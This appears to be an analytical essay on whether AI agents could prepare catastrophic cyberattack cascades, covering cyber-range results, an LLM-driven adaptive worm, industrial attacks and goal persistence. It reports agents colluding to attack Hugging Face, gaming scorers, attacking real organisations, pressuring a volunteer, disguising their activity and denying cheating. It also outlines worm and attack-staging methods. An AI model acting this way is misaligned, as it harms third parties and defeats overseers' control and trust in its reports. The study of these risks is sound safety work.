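AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The best models were still making progress when they reached that limit, so AISI expects they would have got further with a higher one.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart of steps completed against tokens used. The token axis is logarithmic, which means that each equal distance along it multiplies the number of tokens by the same amount. If a model's progress is roughly a straight line on such a chart, it follows

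steps = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

where *a* and *b* differ from model to model. Each tenfold increase in tokens then buys *b* more steps. For example, a model that reached step 12 with 10 million tokens and step 18 with 100 million would need a billion to reach step 24.

Increasing the token budget is at first a cheap way to get more work out of a run. By AISI's July 2026 figures, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a billion would cost about $850, which is probably less than an expert would charge for 20 hours. But two more tenfold increases would raise the cost to about $85,000. An attacker could not get from hours of work to months just by letting the same model run longer, unless the later steps were much easier than the earlier ones. Older models gain even less from a larger budget. GPT-4o's progress levels off early, and extra tokens add almost nothing after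 that.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, follows many common security recommendations, and has no planted route for an attacker. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence authority, helped review the design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

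Two models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November shortly before its release, did so in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in 11, and an infrastructure problem cut one more run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs still leave some doubt about reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get that result about one time in 20. But these results are far more consistent than any AISI reported in May, and the network was harder.

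GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An agent that works towards one objective for almost two days without human help has considerable coherence within a run, however difficult the range is.

The agents also did some kinds of design-phase work. They formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This behavior is better evidence for compression than performance on The Last Ones, where the agents only had to find a route somebody had put there.

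Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, contrasts the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, with the five months that AISI spent designing, building and securing the range's network. This contrast doesn't measure compression, because breaking into a network need not take as long as building it. Measuring compression would require knowing how long skilled people take to break into Zero Energy.

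A setup mistake also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, though no login details. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) calls this "a position of assumped compromise". AISI plans to test future agents from both outside and inside the network. The range ran automatic protection on its machines, but no security team monitored it. It had no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on, and the objective was narrow. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.

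Despite this list, AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network was easier to attack than a closely monitored company's network, but the models might have done better on it with a larger budget or a better scaffold. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But the successes that the testing company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* did not extend to fully hardened targets.

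Breaking into a company is one part of designing a cascade. On these ranges, the agent succeeds when it controls the network, and the run ends there. An agent building something like NotPetya would still have to write code that spreads on its own.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an AI-driven cascade. It describes a worm in which each copy uses a language model to examine a target machine and work out an attack on it. The model runs on machines the worm has already captured. Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya instead each carried a fixed set of ways to break in, so owners who had closed those routes were safe.

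The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, and nobody steered it after release. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and got working copies of itself running on 20.4. The copies reached about five generations in the average trial, each generation made by the one before, and seven in two trials.

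Guan and colleagues also report that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified, so the counts are safer to use. Their figure for machines that received a copy, 61.8%, does match 20.4 of 33.

The worm got this far even though only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Attempts usually failed because the model chose a reasonable attack but wrote faulty code for it. Other copies then tried the same machine again, and one of them often got in, so an agent that can recognise failure and retry doesn't have to be very reliable.

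The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model was trained. On three more machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts, using public descriptions that it looked up during the attack. WannaCry's makers had to add a new exploit by hand before release, whereas the adaptive worm does that kind of engineering while it spreads. Part of the design phase therefore happens after release, which counts against premise 1, that the agent must design the cascade before it can spread.

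But the agent in this worm designed only the attack on each machine. Guan and colleagues wrote the scaffold, which includes a memory, a library of attack guidance, and rules that make the agent abandon an approach that keeps failing. They also wrote the tools the worm uses to copy itself, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do that unaided. With those tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The seven days don't include the researchers' work on the scaffold.

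The scaffold matters for premise 4 too. Guan and colleagues report that when they gave the model only an instruction and a set of tools, it quickly filled its working memory with output and lost track of its objective. They therefore split the work into many separate calls to the model, each containing only the information needed for one small job, such as proposing a plan or checking whether that plan had already failed. The worm pursued one aim for a week, but ordinary code kept it on course by repeatedly restating the task to the model.

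The experiment doesn't show whether an agent could build the scaffold, since nobody asked one to. The worm ran on a publicly available model from 2025 that was small enough for a single graphics processor and far weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy. A stronger model might be able to write much of the scaffold itself. This is plausible because a model wrote almost all of VoidLink, a large attack toolkit, in about a week, although VoidLink's developer handled the testing.

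A worm like this has to run on a model that people can download, because the company that controls a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could cut off the worm's access. In July, AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on its cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap can be larger on particular skills. In tests of exploit development by NIST, the US standards institute, the downloadable Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of success in none of 41 cases, while the most capable models averaged 20. But a different model could design the worm, so this gap limits the worm's abilities after release more than its design.

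The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, and none had software to detect intruders. Even so, the worm reached a new machine only about once every eight hours on average, whereas Slammer infected about 75,000 in ten minutes. The worm may have spread faster in the main trials because it used shared processors instead of relying on captured ones. A worm this slow would give defenders a chance to disconnect machines, though one that adapts to each target would be harder to stop with a single patch.

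### Time horizons

None of these experiments tests months of design work. Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks agents can complete by how long an expert would take, can help show how far agents are from that. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours on Zero Energy is not a horizon, because the same work might take an expert a day or a month.

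In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded the new trend. Using METR's tests of software engineering, a broader skill, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

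AISI's tasks are too short to show how long a task would have to be before Mythos Preview started to fail. The longest task used for these estimates takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI has timed people on just over a third of the tasks, and the expert times for the rest are estimates.

METR reached a similar limit in May 2026. It put the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours (two working days) or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The models that solved Zero Energy are newer than the one METR measured.

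### From two days to a team's six months

Suppose, nevertheless, that 16 hours was the right figure for May 2026 and that horizons keep doubling every four months. One can then estimate when they would reach the work of a whole project. If *h* is the current horizon, *H* the size of the project in hours and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

*D* × log₂(*H* / *h*)

Symantec estimated that five to ten people worked on Stuxnet for six months. At about 173 working hours a month, that is roughly 5,200 to 10,400 hours, or 325 to 650 times the 16-hour horizon. The horizon would have to double 8.3 to 9.3 times to reach that length, which would take 33 to 37 months, until the first half of 2029.

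The table applies the same formula to smaller amounts of work. The hours for the Morris and Witty worms assume one person working full time for the longest period the dates suggest, which is five weeks for Morris and two weeks for Witty. The last column uses AISI's older doubling time of eight months.

| Work | Hours | Doublings above 16 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
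| Stuxnet's core team, ten people | 10,400 | 9.3 | 37 months | 75 months |
| Stuxnet's core team, five people | 5,200 | 8.3 | 33 months | 67 months |
| One member of that team | 1,040 | 6.0 | 24 months | 48 months |
| Morris worm | 200 | 3.6 | 15 months | 29 months |
| Witty worm | 80 | 2.3 | 9 months | 19 months |

These dates are less precise than they look. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction, and its estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half in three months. The larger problem is that the calculation treats a project as one enormous task, which can make the dates too late or too early.

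The estimate is too long if the agent can divide the work, because its horizon then only has to cover the longest piece it can't break up. Symantec's hypothetical team split 5,200 hours of work among people who each did 1,040, and each person's hours would have consisted of many smaller jobs. If no job took more than a 40-hour week, an agent's horizon would have to grow only two and a half times, from 16 hours to 40, which would take about five months at the faster rate.

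Dividing a project into pieces helps much more when the agent can tell whether each piece works. Suppose a project has ten pieces and an agent gets each one right half the time. If it can't check them, it will get all ten right about once in a thousand tries at the whole project. If it has a reliable test for each piece and repeats only the failures, it will need about 20 attempts at single pieces on average. The adaptive worm benefited from this, because an attacker can easily check whether it has gained control of a machine.

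The estimated wait is too short if a project is harder than its pieces. AISI's tasks are self-contained, and somebody has already decided what the agent should do. A person running a six-month project also has to decide which jobs are worth doing, fit the results together and change the plan when a job fails. An agent could complete 650 two-day tasks, or 10,400 hours of work, without showing that it can do any of this. A 50% horizon also means that the agent fails half the tasks of that length, and Symantec's hours cover only the core team, not its support staff or the spying.

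The right row of the table to use also depends on what a catastrophe would require. Stuxnet's makers wanted precision that an indiscriminate attacker wouldn't need, so the first two rows may greatly overstate the work. But neither the Morris worm nor Witty came close to causing mass casualties, and an agent that could write a similar worm in one run could not necessarily cause a catastrophe with it.

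## Which parts of the work stay slow

Time horizons measure hours of skilled work, but an attack also involves days of waiting. An agent that could do all of Stuxnet's engineering in an afternoon might still have to wait three weeks for equipment to arrive. If enough of the design phase is spent waiting, premise 3 could hold however fast agents become.

Four parts of the work seem most likely to stay slow. An attacker may need private knowledge that nobody can deduce from a textbook, such as how one refinery has set up its safety equipment. Trials on physical equipment take as long as the equipment takes to run. Some ways of gaining access depend on when other people act, because a phishing email does nothing until somebody opens it, and a corrupted update reaches customers only when they install it. Staying unnoticed can also mean working slowly, since defenders are more likely to spot a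 sudden burst of activity than a few commands a day.

Whoever wrote Slammer probably faced hardly any of these delays, and an agent already working inside a software company might not have to wait for access. The delays matter most when an attacker wants to affect a particular target or make machinery do something dangerous.

### Two stages of an industrial attack

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides attacks on industrial systems into two stages. Stage 1 is espionage. The attackers choose a way in, enter the network, set up a means of sending commands and collect information about the plant. In stage 2 they use that information to develop an attack on that particular system, test it and carry it out.

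Assante and Lee say that attackers who want a reliable effect must test on similar or identical systems. For a serious effect, they may have to buy the same equipment and software the plant uses. Development and testing can therefore cause a long gap between the two stages. An AI agent acting alone would find this step especially difficult, because it would need money, a delivery address and probably somebody to plug in the equipment. Cyber ranges such as AISI's Cooling Tower don't measure this kind of delay, since testers can reset the simulation after a failure.

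Defenders normally see very little of stage 2, because the attackers work elsewhere with stolen data. Assante and Lee suggest that governments could watch for unusual purchases of industrial equipment. That would give some warning of a slow attack, but not of one that needed no equipment.

The model also allows for shortcuts. Attackers can skip stage 1 if they can reach the plant's control equipment directly from the internet, or if they have already stolen a description of the plant from another company. Stage 2 is much easier if attackers only want to interrupt a process, rather than make it behave in a particular way. This fits NotPetya, which stopped port equipment that the attackers had probably never studied.

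The Havex campaign shows that stage 1 can happen without stage 2. For at least three years, its operators gathered information from industrial sites, with thousands of victims worldwide. When Assante and Lee wrote, nobody had seen any sign of stage 2. This doesn't show that stage 2 is hard, because the operators may have wanted only the information, which can be more valuable than an attack. Anyone who later obtained it would have much of stage 1 done already, at least until the plants changed their equipment.

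### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that attackers have to trade speed against intensity and control, so hurrying usually means less of one or both. Speed is how soon an operation produces its effect. Intensity is how badly it affects each target and how many targets it affects. Control is how well the attackers can direct the systems they have entered and what happens as a result.

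Improving one of these tends to make the others worse. Attackers in a hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes. If they enter more systems, more victims might notice them. They can reduce these risks by taking longer. Maschmeyer thinks only exceptionally skilled and lucky attackers would escape the trade-off.

He tests the idea on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. The fastest, against the election commission's computers, took two or three months to prepare, and officials restored the computers from backups before election day. A blackout in December 2015 took 19 months to prepare. Sandworm, the group later responsible for NotPetya, needed five months to get from the power companies' office computers to their control systems, and another 14 to learn how to operate them. The blackout left 230,000 people without power for six hours, until staff restored it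 by hand.

Sandworm attacked the grid again a year later with a tool that could in theory have done lasting physical damage. The attackers made a basic error that a test on matching equipment might have caught, and the power was back in 75 minutes. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for this attack, but he had already counted 19 of them for the first blackout.

These figures measure time between events, so the 14 months of learning may include weeks when the attackers were busy elsewhere. Five operations in one country are also a small sample. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's conclusion about the limited usefulness of such operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that operations relying on secret exploitation always face the trade-off. If he is right, an AI agent would face it too. But the trade-off holds only when everything else is equal, so a better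 attacker could improve on all three. For example, an agent that reads a plant's stolen documents in an hour loses less control by hurrying than a person who has time to read only a tenth of them.

NotPetya took six months by Maschmeyer's count and did the most widespread damage of the five. Sandworm rehearsed part of the method on two financial institutions between January and March 2017, so even this reckless attack involved some testing. Maschmeyer attributes the attack's scale to a loss of control, which he treats as a drawback because a state wants to harm its enemy without harming everyone else.

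An agent that wanted a catastrophe would not care about that drawback. NotPetya is also the only one of the five that Maschmeyer thinks had a measurable effect on the balance of power. His trade-off explains why careful states move slowly, but it is less reassuring about a reckless agent. It still limits recklessness somewhat, because a poorly controlled attack may fail. He also rates NotPetya's effect on individual targets as only medium. An attack that killed people in many places would need severe effects on many targets, and his theory implies that speed and control would suffer most in such an attack.

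### Triton

In 2017, two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia, exposed an attack on the safety equipment that stops the plant when conditions become dangerous. Investigators called the attackers' tools Triton. An attacker who controlled the safety equipment could have kept it from preventing an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) dates the break-in to May 2017 at the latest. On 2 June the attackers accidentally stopped the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery a week later. The attackers stayed in the network for two more months and tested their programs several times. On 4 August the safety equipment stopped the refinery again, and this time investigators found the cause. Petro Rabigh lost ten days of production and about $938,000 in revenue, but the attack did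 no physical damage.

Idaho National Laboratory describes the August shutdown as deliberate, but sources told E&E News that it was probably another accident and that the attackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment to strike. That seems more likely, because the equipment is designed to trigger a safe shutdown. Attackers who wanted to cause an explosion would have gained nothing from one, and it revealed their intrusion.

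It is unclear how long the hackers had been preparing. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* reports that security firms traced the hackers' activity in the plant back to 2014. E&E News also mentions activity from 2014, but appears to mean the group's activity in general. The preparation may therefore have taken three months or three years.

Time and money did not make the Triton attackers' tools reliable. Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric, which made the safety equipment, said the attackers had unlimited resources and plenty of time to plan. They had tailored Triton to the exact version of the equipment at Petro Rabigh, and it still had glitches that led to its discovery. A faster agent might have found the glitches by checking the code more thoroughly. But if they appeared only on real equipment in a working plant, the agent would have needed the same equipment for testing or run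 the same risk of discovery.

Tailoring also makes an attack like Triton hard to turn into a cascade, since other plants have different equipment. An attacker with enough agents could prepare attacks on 50 plants in parallel, in about the time needed for one. Hiding all 50 would be harder. If each plant independently had a 5% chance of discovering the attack and warning the others, the chance of at least one discovery would be

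1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Working faster would reduce that risk if it left each plant's staff less time to notice the attackers. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers went undetected through one shutdown and were discovered after a second one two months later.

### The October 2022 blackout

Sandworm prepared a later attack on Ukraine's grid much faster than its first. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated the later attack and dates the break-in to June 2022 or earlier (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023, *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*). Sandworm appears to have finished the industrial part of the attack by 23 September, perhaps only two months after it reached the system that controlled the victim's substations.

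The blackout came on 10 October, as Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Two days later, Sandworm destroyed data on the victim's office computers. According to SC Media's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year*, the outage lasted less than a day.

The two-month figure depends on the date of a single file and on an estimate of when the attackers gained access. They had deleted some evidence, so the figure could be wrong by several weeks. Even so, the attackers took about four months from the first known intrusion to the blackout, far less than the 19 months in 2015. Proska and colleagues think the group probably saved time by using lighter, more general tools than before. It also attempted fewer kinds of disruption, and by then it had been attacking Ukraine's power companies for eight years.

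The comparison suggests that much of the 14 months Sandworm once needed to learn about control systems was due to inexperience rather than physical constraints. Proska and colleagues also expect the group to be able to develop similar attacks quickly against other manufacturers' equipment. If experience with one system helps that much with the next, an AI model that learned a great deal about industrial equipment in training might start with some of the same advantage. It would still have to find out how a particular victim had arranged its substations, and nobody knows how much of the two months that took.

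### Two verdicts on hardened targets

Irregular found no clear improvement in avoiding detection when it compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even though this is partly a skill and newer models might be expected to do it better. Astra scored 52% on the detection-avoidance tests and Sol scored 51%. But the average success rate on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol.

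If this pattern continues, agents will get much better at breaking in before they get better at hiding. That would fit Google's observation that attackers' AI tools "trade stealth for velocity". But only a handful of tasks determined the evasion score, because the evasion tests are part of a 22-task set that also covers two other skills. A single comparison between two models also can't show that evasion will stay difficult.

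Irregular also reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong, layered protection. Astra solved 39% of the challenges it rated Hard but none of those it rated Elite. Yet OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the model a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the first that the company has given to any model. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

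- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and develop working exploits without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. Both findings can be true because the companies tested different things. Irregular counted how often the model succeeded on a fixed set of challenges. OpenAI could conclude from a few successes on difficult systems that Astra was capable of such attacks, even if it would fail on many others. OpenAI also limits its claim to cases where Astra has "the right tools and access".

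The browser tests also differed. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, and says that Astra's attack would have needed another flaw to succeed against an ordinary setup. In OpenAI's tests, Astra got past that protection too, which made the attack complete. A target classed as hardened in OpenAI's tests may also be easier than one of Irregular's Elite challenges.

Neither of OpenAI's conditions explicitly requires the model to go unnoticed. A model could meet the first by attacking a browser in a lab where nobody was trying to detect it and still be mediocre at evading a company's security team.

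The browser and operating system also differ from a refinery because an attacker can get a copy of them. An agent can attack its own copy thousands of times without alerting anyone or waiting for a delivery. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that agents can speed up the search for flaws in common software, which a worm needs to spread widely, but it doesn't show that they can shorten the preparation for an attack like Triton.

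### What a speed-up leaves

A simple formula shows how much the slow part matters:

new time = slow part + compressible part / speed-up

Amdahl's law applies here too, because the slow part takes just as long however fast the agent works. Suppose a project takes people 26 weeks, roughly the six months Symantec estimated for Stuxnet's later version, and an agent does the work that can be sped up 50 times as fast. If 20% of the project is slow, that part still takes 5.2 weeks and the other 20.8 weeks shrink to 0.4, for a total of 5.6 weeks. If only 2% is slow, the project takes 1.0 week.

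| Slow share of a 26-week project | Ten times as fast | Fifty times as fast | Compressible work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.3 weeks | 13.3 weeks | 13.0 weeks |
| 20% | 7.3 weeks | 5.6 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 2% | 3.1 weeks | 1.0 week | 0.5 weeks |

The shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real attack. At a slow share of 20%, an infinitely fast agent would save less than three days compared with one that is fifty times faster. An attacker would then gain much more by removing a delay, for example by buying stolen plans or choosing a target that needs no physical trials. The formula also leaves out the small amount of time an attacker could save by doing the compressible work during the waits.

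The 2015 blackout shows how difficult it is to choose the share of the work that stays slow. If none of the 14 months of learning could have been shortened, a fifty-fold speed-up of the other five months would have cut the total from 19 months to 14.1. But Sandworm's record in 2022 suggests that people could shorten much of that learning, so an agent probably could too. The slow share depends on what the attacker already knows as well as on the target.

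The share of the work that stays slow could be very small for an indiscriminate worm that uses flaws in common software, but it would probably be much larger for an attack that had to make the machinery at a particular plant fail dangerously. People who disagree about premise 3 may therefore agree on how fast agents can work and differ only about which of these attacks a catastrophe would require.

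Even a week is a long time for an agent to run. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range lasted 42.6 hours, about a quarter of a week. But an agent that only had to wait could be idle for most of the week, and waiting requires much less coherence than working.

### Waiting without a goal

The connection between preparation and a delayed attack can be very simple, so a long wait supports premise 4 less than it seems to. In October 2022, Sandworm scheduled a data-wiping program to run on the office computers at chosen times. After that, the computers needed only a clock and a stored instruction. Stuxnet's built-in check for its target served a similar purpose.

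An agent could do the same within one run by finishing its preparations, leaving a program to wait for a date or an update, and stopping. In later runs, the agent would not need to want the outcome or even know about the program. This works only if the agent can specify in advance what should trigger the program and what the program should do.

The Triton attackers seem to have been waiting for something less definite. Recognising the right moment to attack a refinery could require political judgement as well as knowledge of the plant. They also had to keep their access, which a timer could not have done for them. E&E News reports that when Petro Rabigh's security team changed passwords and added a second login step, the attackers found a way to intercept the new codes.

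However, a stored instruction could start an agent instead of a fixed program. The instruction might be for a new run each morning to check that a connection still works and repair it if necessary. That run could be resourceful in making the repair without having any goal beyond the morning's task. But it might refuse the instruction or report it, as with any plan left in a file.

Somebody else can also decide when to attack. Proska and colleagues suggest that Sandworm may have had its attack ready up to three weeks early and waited for a particular moment, though they lack the evidence to link the attack to the missile strikes. If the group was waiting for the strikes, the people maintaining its access could have acted on a single message without knowing the military plan. Proska and colleagues also found signs that the people behind the two parts of the attack may not have coordinated.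 The group had removed traces from the control system, but its data-destroying program didn't affect that system, where it could have removed more.

During waits like these, the agent needs a persistent goal only if something unexpected happens that neither the stored instruction nor the run it starts can handle. That is more likely during a long wait on a network whose defenders are looking for intruders. If the agent prepares its attack on its own copy of common software, no defenders are watching, and it may not have to wait long.

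## Whether one long run already amounts to a persistent goal

Suppose an agent designs a cascade in a single two-day run. People who think design is a bottleneck can reply that the run itself requires sustained, coherent planning, because the agent must keep pursuing the same aim through dozens of failed attempts and changes of method. One could say that an agent that can do this already has a persistent goal.

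This reply is partly right, because a long run needs what Carlsmith calls execution coherence just as much as a series of runs does. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range lasted almost two days, according to Help Net Security, and an agent that kept losing track of its aim would not have finished.

But the four premises were meant to show that the agent needs a cross-context goal. The reply shows only that the agent must keep its aim for as long as the design takes. Hardly anyone would deny that, and it does little to identify which models are dangerous. A model that adopted a destructive aim in one run out of 1,000, and lost it when the run ended, could still meet this weaker requirement. Auditors who watched 100 of its runs would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

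### Three kinds of goal

An agent may work towards a harmful end because it is pursuing an *assigned task past its limits*, like a plumber who breaks into the flat upstairs as the quickest way to stop a leak. It may have a *goal that arose during the run*, like a plumber who sees a valuable painting while fixing a leak and decides to steal it. Or it may have a *standing cross-context goal*, like a plumber who gives every customer a card for a rival firm.

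All three plumbers can be patient and inventive for a whole day, so one visit may not be enough to tell them apart. A better test for an agent is whether a fresh copy, in another setting and without the notes from the first run, would resume the project. "Resume" here means working towards the same end, since a copy without notes can't know how far the first one got. The table shows the expected results when first the notes and then the setting change.

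| Kind of goal | Fresh copy, same task, with notes | Fresh copy, same task, no notes | Fresh copy, different task, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task pursued past its limits | Probably continues | May overstep again in a similar way | Does not resume |
| Goal that arose during the run | May continue, if the notes persuade it | Usually does not resume | Does not resume |
| Standing cross-context goal | Continues | Starts again | Starts again when it sees an opening |

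If a copy resumes the project in a different setting, that is strong evidence of a persistent goal. Not resuming it is weaker evidence against one, because the copy may have seen no opportunity, or may have suspected a test and waited.

An agent can also pass the test out of habit, without pursuing a continuing project. If it cheats whenever it gets stuck, it will cheat in the new setting too, but that cheating may not advance anything it did before. A design that takes months requires runs that build on one another.

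### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and roughly 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined the messages and the agents' recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

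Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be attacked in the way the test requires. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not read those records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

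Most of this looks like agents pursuing an assigned task beyond its limits. One agent that directed much of the cheating research apparently lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. If its goal had been to damage Hugging Face, that finding would have given it no reason to lose interest.

Other behavior fits this explanation less well. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Some also left programs that would report back to the board after their runs ended. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do either. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. They realised the attack was out of bounds, but they thought it would help the shared research and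 were generally inclined to help their peers. The shared project therefore seems to have arisen during the runs, though the inclination to help may have predated them, since a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

OpenAI had accidentally run something close to the fresh-copy test a few days earlier. Agents had been using another message board in June, and the company erased it on 6 July. New runs began the following evening, and within about 20 hours some agents were exchanging messages again. Later that day, another agent, unaware of these exchanges, set up what became the main board. So agents rebuilt a way to collaborate more than once without the old notes. But their setting was almost the same as before, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they resumed a plan from June. A tendency to collaborate whenever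 they get stuck and can reach one another would explain what they did.

Notes allowed the project to pass from one agent to another. The agent that founded the main board gave a file of findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the runs had ended them. Activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. This drop is roughly what one would expect if the project depended on those runs, but it could also have happened because the agents had learned little of use from the attack.

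Wijk and colleagues could not try the fresh-copy test because about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that they could not query. Their investigation did not cover whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern. They also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They warn that this reliance may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

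### Tests that reached real people

In late July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges with access to the open internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

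AISI says the agents overstepped because they were trying to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt is only a partial explanation.

When people publicly challenged its code, the agent behind the attempted supply-chain attack edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. This is a good candidate for scheming if scheming means covert misalignment, but the agent seems to have done it all for a task it received at the start of the run.

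One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The two companies train their models separately, so a goal that training had built into one model would not explain the other's behavior. A simpler explanation is that both agents had the same task and the token was useful for it. Work can pass between runs in this way even if nobody has given the agents a shared memory.

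Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a similar problem, found in a check of 141,006 of the company's test runs. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

In one of these runs, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company the model did not know existed, and the model used login details collected there to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself it was in a simulation. The package did not copy itself, so this was not a cascade, but a model that was only trying to solve a puzzle still harmed a company it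 had not chosen.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any of these models was pursuing a goal of its own. The company is judging its own products, but some details support its conclusion. An internal research model ended its attack without prompting once it concluded the target was real. The older Opus 4.7 reached a similar conclusion in four runs and carried on each time. In two of those runs, it did so because it decided the real company must be part of the exercise.

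Those four runs all attacked the same company because it happened to share a name with the fictional target. They could choose the same victim without sharing notes or having a standing goal. When separate runs share a setup, similar misconduct is therefore weak evidence of a goal that persists across contexts.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tests, including Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often denied it afterwards. This tendency is persistent in the sense that it lasts as long as the model is in use, but the figures don't show that later cheating built on earlier cheating.

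### Astra's simulated attacks

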